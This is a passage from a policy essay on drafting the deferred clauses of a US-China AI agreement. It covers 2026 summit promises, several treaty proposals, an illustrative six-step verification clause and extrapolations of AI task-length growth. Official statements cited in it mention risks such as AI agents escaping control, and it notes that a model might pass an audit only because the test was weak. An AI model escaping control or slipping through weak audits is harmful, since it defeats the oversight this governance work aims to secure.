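Some proposals go further by giving the parties keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt the others' development by withholding its key. This would be a powerful tool against breaches of an agreed limit but a poor way to enforce a promise to agree, because a state would be unlikely to sign if it could lose the use of its own data centres for rejecting a later draft.

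Each of these measures also gives a government a reason to stay out of the treaty and reduce its dependence on the countries applying the pressure. China was already trying to become self-sufficient in chips, but the American export restrictions that began on a large scale in 2022 made this more urgent and gave Chinese buyers more reason to use domestic chips. Pressure from a small group of rich countries can also make an AI treaty look like an attempt to protect their companies, especially if they keep developing the technology they deny to others.

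India's nuclear programme shows that this objection is strongest for large countries that can afford to build their own industry. A small country with no chip factories may not have that option. An AI agreement could therefore use access to computing to bring in many smaller states, but it would need some other bargain between the United States and China. Each would have to want the later limits, or at least fear the other's unrestricted development more than limits on itself.

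## Drafting the deferred clauses of an AI agreement

The United States and China have no agreement that limits AI, but in September 2026 they promised to hold talks and to set up a warning channel. Anyone drafting a stronger commitment would start from those two promises.

### What the two governments have promised so far

American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States. China's commerce ministry treated it as part of the existing trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side, said afterwards that the two governments had agreed on an emergency line for AI safety incidents. He also hoped to discuss protocols for the main risks, such as AI agents that escape control, according to the Hong Kong business newspaper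 信報財經新聞 (*貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*).

President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September. That night the White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council released its own text the next day. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Both texts commit the two countries to a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to a communication channel for incidents. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text.

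The two governments also use different names for the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, and its own text still uses "AI". This difference does no harm in a summit statement, but a treaty that used both names and defined neither would let each government argue later about which systems it covers.

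Neither government has defined "incident". Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the White House did not explain the word. It is also unclear what notice each side would give the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a law at home that makes its AI developers disclose serious incidents. The two sides would then have to settle how grave an incident must be before one warns the other, and probably assign technical staff to the job.

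Other experts in the same article would define the scope differently. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson also includes unexpected behaviour during AI research. Only her definition would cover an experiment that went wrong without hurting anyone, which might be the warning the other country most needed.

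On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of them. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he described the dialogue as a way to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. Secretary of State Marco Rubio was more guarded that day, saying that technical conversations had taken place but there was nothing to announce. He called the subject "still a work in progress" (IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026)).

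Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on human control of military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first version would cover an automated air-defence gun, but the second might not.

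We can't settle which version the presidents meant because, according to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included the understanding. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi asked for coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the military understanding would work. The understanding is an aspiration, and compliance with it would be especially hard to check.

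On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of their content, their timing or how the two countries would apply them.

The evidence that the US government opposes slowing AI development is much stronger than the evidence that China's does. Trump had asked American companies not to slow down. Before the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Xi's remarks in the same report are about keeping AI under human control, so the claim about China rests on Trump's word. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that dialogue must not drift towards global governance.

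The two sides later set the next AI dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article in Taiwan's United Daily News. It is unclear whether the meeting took place. If it did, the governments kept their only dated promise, but they could do that just by meeting, as trade negotiators did when they opened the services talks on time in 2000.

People who follow these summits disagree about why they produce so little. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist quoted in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), thinks Xi's aim was to keep talking and drag things out. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could support, which would make even a thin agreement an achievement. The two explanations lead to different predictions only once someone proposes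 a concrete next step, which is a reason to propose one early.

### How three proposals deal with missing verification

MIRI's draft treaty contains immediate limits, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a fuller version. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more than about 16 H100 chips in one cluster would have to move them to a declared site. If inspectors couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off.

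This is the most direct answer to missing verification, because the uncertainty costs the owner of the chips money, which gives the owner a reason to pay for better methods. It is also the hardest to accept, because a government that signed would have to idle expensive data centres on the first day, and violations of such a low cap would be hard to detect.

MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) also proposes a staged route. Governments would first build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means of restricting dangerous AI, and later use it for an internationally agreed halt. More governments could agree to the first stage than to the halt. But states built an excellent monitoring network for the nuclear test ban and still haven't brought the ban into force.

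Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty. Developers that use more than a set amount of computation to train a model would need audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. States could begin with measures that work now and tighten the audits as the science improves.

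Their treaty has the advantage of needing no new chips. Its weak point is who would do the auditing. AI safety institutes are mostly national bodies, so Beijing would have to trust an American audit of an American company, or their network would have to send foreign auditors into some of the world's most secretive laboratories. A model might also pass only because the test was poor, as in the company trial that Finke discusses.

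The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, includes a period for developing verification in its Plan A. Setting time aside is more honest than assuming inspectors will be ready when the treaty is. The value of such a period depends on what developers may do during it and what happens if the methods aren't ready when it ends. If companies may keep training larger models, the treaty has deferred the limit, and the gap between the leading developers' abilities and the inspectors' will widen.

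Critics doubt that Plan A is politically feasible, and the events of 2026 mostly support them. Trump has told companies not to slow down, and his science adviser rejects anything resembling global governance. The best reply is that political positions can change quickly. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails to AI in September, but in November he promised joint ones with China. Soviet leaders reversed their position on foreign inspectors in about two years. MIRI concedes that the political will for its own agreement does not exist yet, but publishes the text so that governments can use it if that changes. That seems a reasonable purpose for a draft, though Trump's promise did not say what the guardrails would be, so it is weak evidence that governments will need the draft soon.

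### A clause built up in six steps

The clause below is the author's illustration. It comes from no existing proposal, and its numbers are examples. It assumes an agreement between the United States and China and begins from a sentence that both could sign tomorrow:

> The parties shall endeavour to develop verification measures.

This sentence sets no limit or date and assigns the work to no one, so a government could satisfy it by paying for one workshop. The first addition therefore gives the parties an interim commitment to keep while they wait.

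> 1. Within 60 days of signature, each party shall declare every data centre above 10 megawatts on its territory or run by its companies, and shall admit the other party's inspectors to count the AI chips there. Neither party shall increase the total computing capacity of these data centres by more than 20 per cent a year. These limits do not prejudice the terms of any later agreement.

Like SALT I, this paragraph limits what the other side can already count. SALT I did not limit warheads. To avoid a similar gap, this paragraph limits computing capacity (the number of chips of each type multiplied by that type's performance) rather than just the number of chips. It does not limit improvements in algorithms.

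This addition would be by far the hardest for the two countries to accept. The United States would have to reverse its policy, since Trump said in November that he would keep pushing for new data centres. China would object because it has fewer advanced chips, and equal percentage growth would keep it behind. The last sentence, borrowed from SALT I, makes unequal positions easier to accept, but China would probably also ask for a faster rate of growth.

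> 2. The parties establish a Joint Technical Commission with equal numbers of specialists from each side. Each party shall pay it $50 million a year. Every six months the Commission shall publish its findings on which verification methods work, and neither party may prevent publication.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty could rely on an existing agency for its inspections, but the Moon Agreement and the nuclear ban have no such agency. The Commission's annual budget would be small, at about 1 per cent of the cost of the equipment in one $10 billion data centre.

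The governments would object more to the rest. Kratsios would see it as a step towards global governance, and the best answer is to copy the test-ban organization, which supplies data and lets each state judge whether anyone has cheated. Giving up the right to block publication is a bigger concession than it seems, because once the Commission has reported that a method works, a government can no longer say it is waiting for the technology.

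> 3. Within nine months of signature, the Commission shall test at least one method in a working data centre in each country. From the day of signature, each party shall give the Commission the records it needs for these tests.

The models for this clause are the 1988 experiment at the American and Soviet test sites and the seismologists' three worldwide trials. Its second sentence avoids the Threshold Test Ban Treaty's mistake of delaying data exchange until ratification.

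Security agencies in both countries would resist, but they should resist less if the first trials use equipment that the other side already knows. The United States lets China buy Nvidia's H200 chip under licence, for example, and two of the first private pilots of AI verification use H100 or H200 chips. Each government would choose its own site, so a good result would provide little evidence of how the method performs against a host trying to deceive it. The trials would still be a start, because neither country has yet let the other's officials work inside one of its AI data centres.

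> 4. Eighteen months after signature, and every twelve months after that, each party shall accept or reject in writing every method that the Commission has found to work. A party that rejects a method shall give its reasons and propose an alternative.

This deadline requires the governments to do more than meet, but they don't have to reach an agreement. Each government can meet the deadline on its own, as with nuclear safeguards, so one that didn't reply would be visibly late without holding up the other. An arbitrator could also check whether a reply arrived and contained reasons.

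The paragraph places a moderate burden on governments, which remain free to refuse but must eventually answer. The dates would mean little unless the parties made the agreement binding on signature or applied it provisionally, because ratification could take longer than the whole timetable.

> 5. The limits in paragraph 1 continue until the parties agree to replace them. If the parties have not accepted a method within three years of signature, the permitted increase rises to 30 per cent a year for any party that has hosted its trial and answered every report on time.

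The whaling moratorium, Finke's plan and the two-year rule for seabed mining all reward somebody for stalling. Paragraph 5 gives each side a smaller reward. A government that wants faster growth gets some of it only after cooperating with the trials, while one that wants permanent restriction keeps most of it but gradually loses the rest.

If one party qualifies for the higher rate and the other does not, the second will fall behind and may leave the agreement. Drafters should expect opponents to find this flaw. Governments will also dislike a limit that can outlast the administration that signed it. A fixed end date, the softer alternative, would be easier for them to accept, but a party could also wait it out much more easily.

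> 6. A party may withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, and shall describe those events in writing. Paragraphs 1 to 3 bind it until the notice period ends.

A right to withdraw is the one addition that makes signing easier, especially for rivals with little history of agreements, as Copelovitch and Putnam's findings suggest. Inspectors stay throughout the notice period, which is two months longer than Finke's, so the other government would see construction begin. The drawback is that every later dispute takes place under a threat to leave, although such threats often come to nothing, as with the American threat over the ABM Treaty in 1972.

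The clause still does not commit the parties to a cap on training runs. They have agreed on even less than the United Nations members had when they promised forces to the Security Council. That is a reason not to add that the parties "shall conclude" a cap, even though the words would be easy to add.

These additions are worthwhile only if they improve the clause enough to make up for the lower chance that governments sign. If each of the first five makes the two governments 10 per cent less likely to sign, and we ignore the exit's help in getting signatures, the chance of a signature falls to 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, of what it was. The full clause must then be worth at least 1.7 times as much as the weak one. In the earlier illustrative calculation, an interim limit alone raised the worth of a clause from 0.21 to 0.38, a factor of 1.8, which is just enough.

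If paragraph 1 alone halved the chance of signing, the requirement would rise to about three times, and the bargain would look poor. The drafter should then concede on the growth rate first. Even at 50 per cent a year, the parties would still be declaring their data centres and letting inspectors in, which would create habits and records that would be hard to create later.

### What thirty months could mean

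Even in favourable conditions, governments took thirty months to get from the ozone convention to its first protocol. The growth in the length of tasks that AI models can complete gives one indication of what a similar delay would mean for AI. METR, a research organization, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) puts the doubling time of this length at roughly four months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) gives 4.2 months for a stricter version that requires success 80 per cent of the time.

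If the trend held, the growth over a delay would be

growth = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time) = 2^(30 ÷ 4) = 2^7.5 ≈ 181

so the tasks would be roughly 180 times longer. A model that can now handle 16 hours of skilled work would, on paper, handle about 2,900 hours, which is well over a year of full-time work for one person.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Doublings in 30 months | Growth in task length |
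|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's January 2026 estimate for the period since 2024 | 10.3 | About 1,200-fold |
| 4 months | Anthropic, and close to the UK institute's figure | 7.5 | About 180-fold |
| 7 months | METR's longer trend since 2019 | 4.3 | About 20-fold |

In all three rows, whatever the parties write about today's systems will describe old technology by the time a protocol arrives. A deferred limit would then apply to companies that had already built what it was meant to prevent, so most of its benefit could be gone. An interim limit protects some of that benefit from the first day. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the doublings come from extra computing and half from better algorithms. A limit that stopped all growth in computing would still leave 3.75 doublings in thirty months, or about 13-fold growth. Paragraph 1 allows some growth, so it would achieve less.

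The same calculation is a reason to keep the intervals short. If each doubling takes four months, the trials in paragraph 3 would come after about fivefold growth, and the first decision in paragraph 4 after about 23-fold growth. Deciding early with imperfect methods and deciding again a year later would be better than waiting for perfect methods.

The 180-fold extrapolation is too uncertain to use in a treaty or a speech. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the extrapolation starts at the limit of what anyone can measure and extends 180 times beyond it. A correction in March 2026 lowered some recent values by up to 20 per cent, but this shifts the curve by only about five weeks. An error in the growth rate would change the projection far more, as the table shows, and the rate has changed before. Growth could slow again if money, chips or electricity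 run short, or speed up if AI systems take over more of the research.

METR's tasks are also mostly software work with clear success criteria, and a model that does well on them may still fail at messier jobs. Task length is a poor guide to danger too. A system that can work alone for a year could be much more or much less than 180 times as dangerous as one that can work alone for two days. The case for an interim limit requires only the judgement that thirty months is a long time in this field, which even the slowest row supports.

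### Signs to look for in the first year

Outsiders could tell fairly early whether a clause like this was working.

- **Declarations.** By the third month, both governments have declared their data centres and inspectors have compared at least one list with what they found on site. If the parties are still arguing about which buildings count, the clause is in trouble.
- **Staff and money.** The Commission has a director, a bank account and engineers by the sixth month. The test-ban organization had nine staff about six months after governments adopted its treaty, so a small team is no cause for alarm. An empty office is.
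- **Published failures.** A trial has taken place in each country, and the report lists what went wrong. A report with no faults probably means that the test was too easy or that somebody edited it.
- **Objections that stay still.** A government that doubts a method supplies data or suggests a change. If it raises a new objection each time engineers answer the last one, it probably does not want the limit.
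- **A channel that carries messages.** Companies in both countries have a legal duty to report serious incidents, officials have agreed on what counts as one, and someone has sent a test alert and received a reply.
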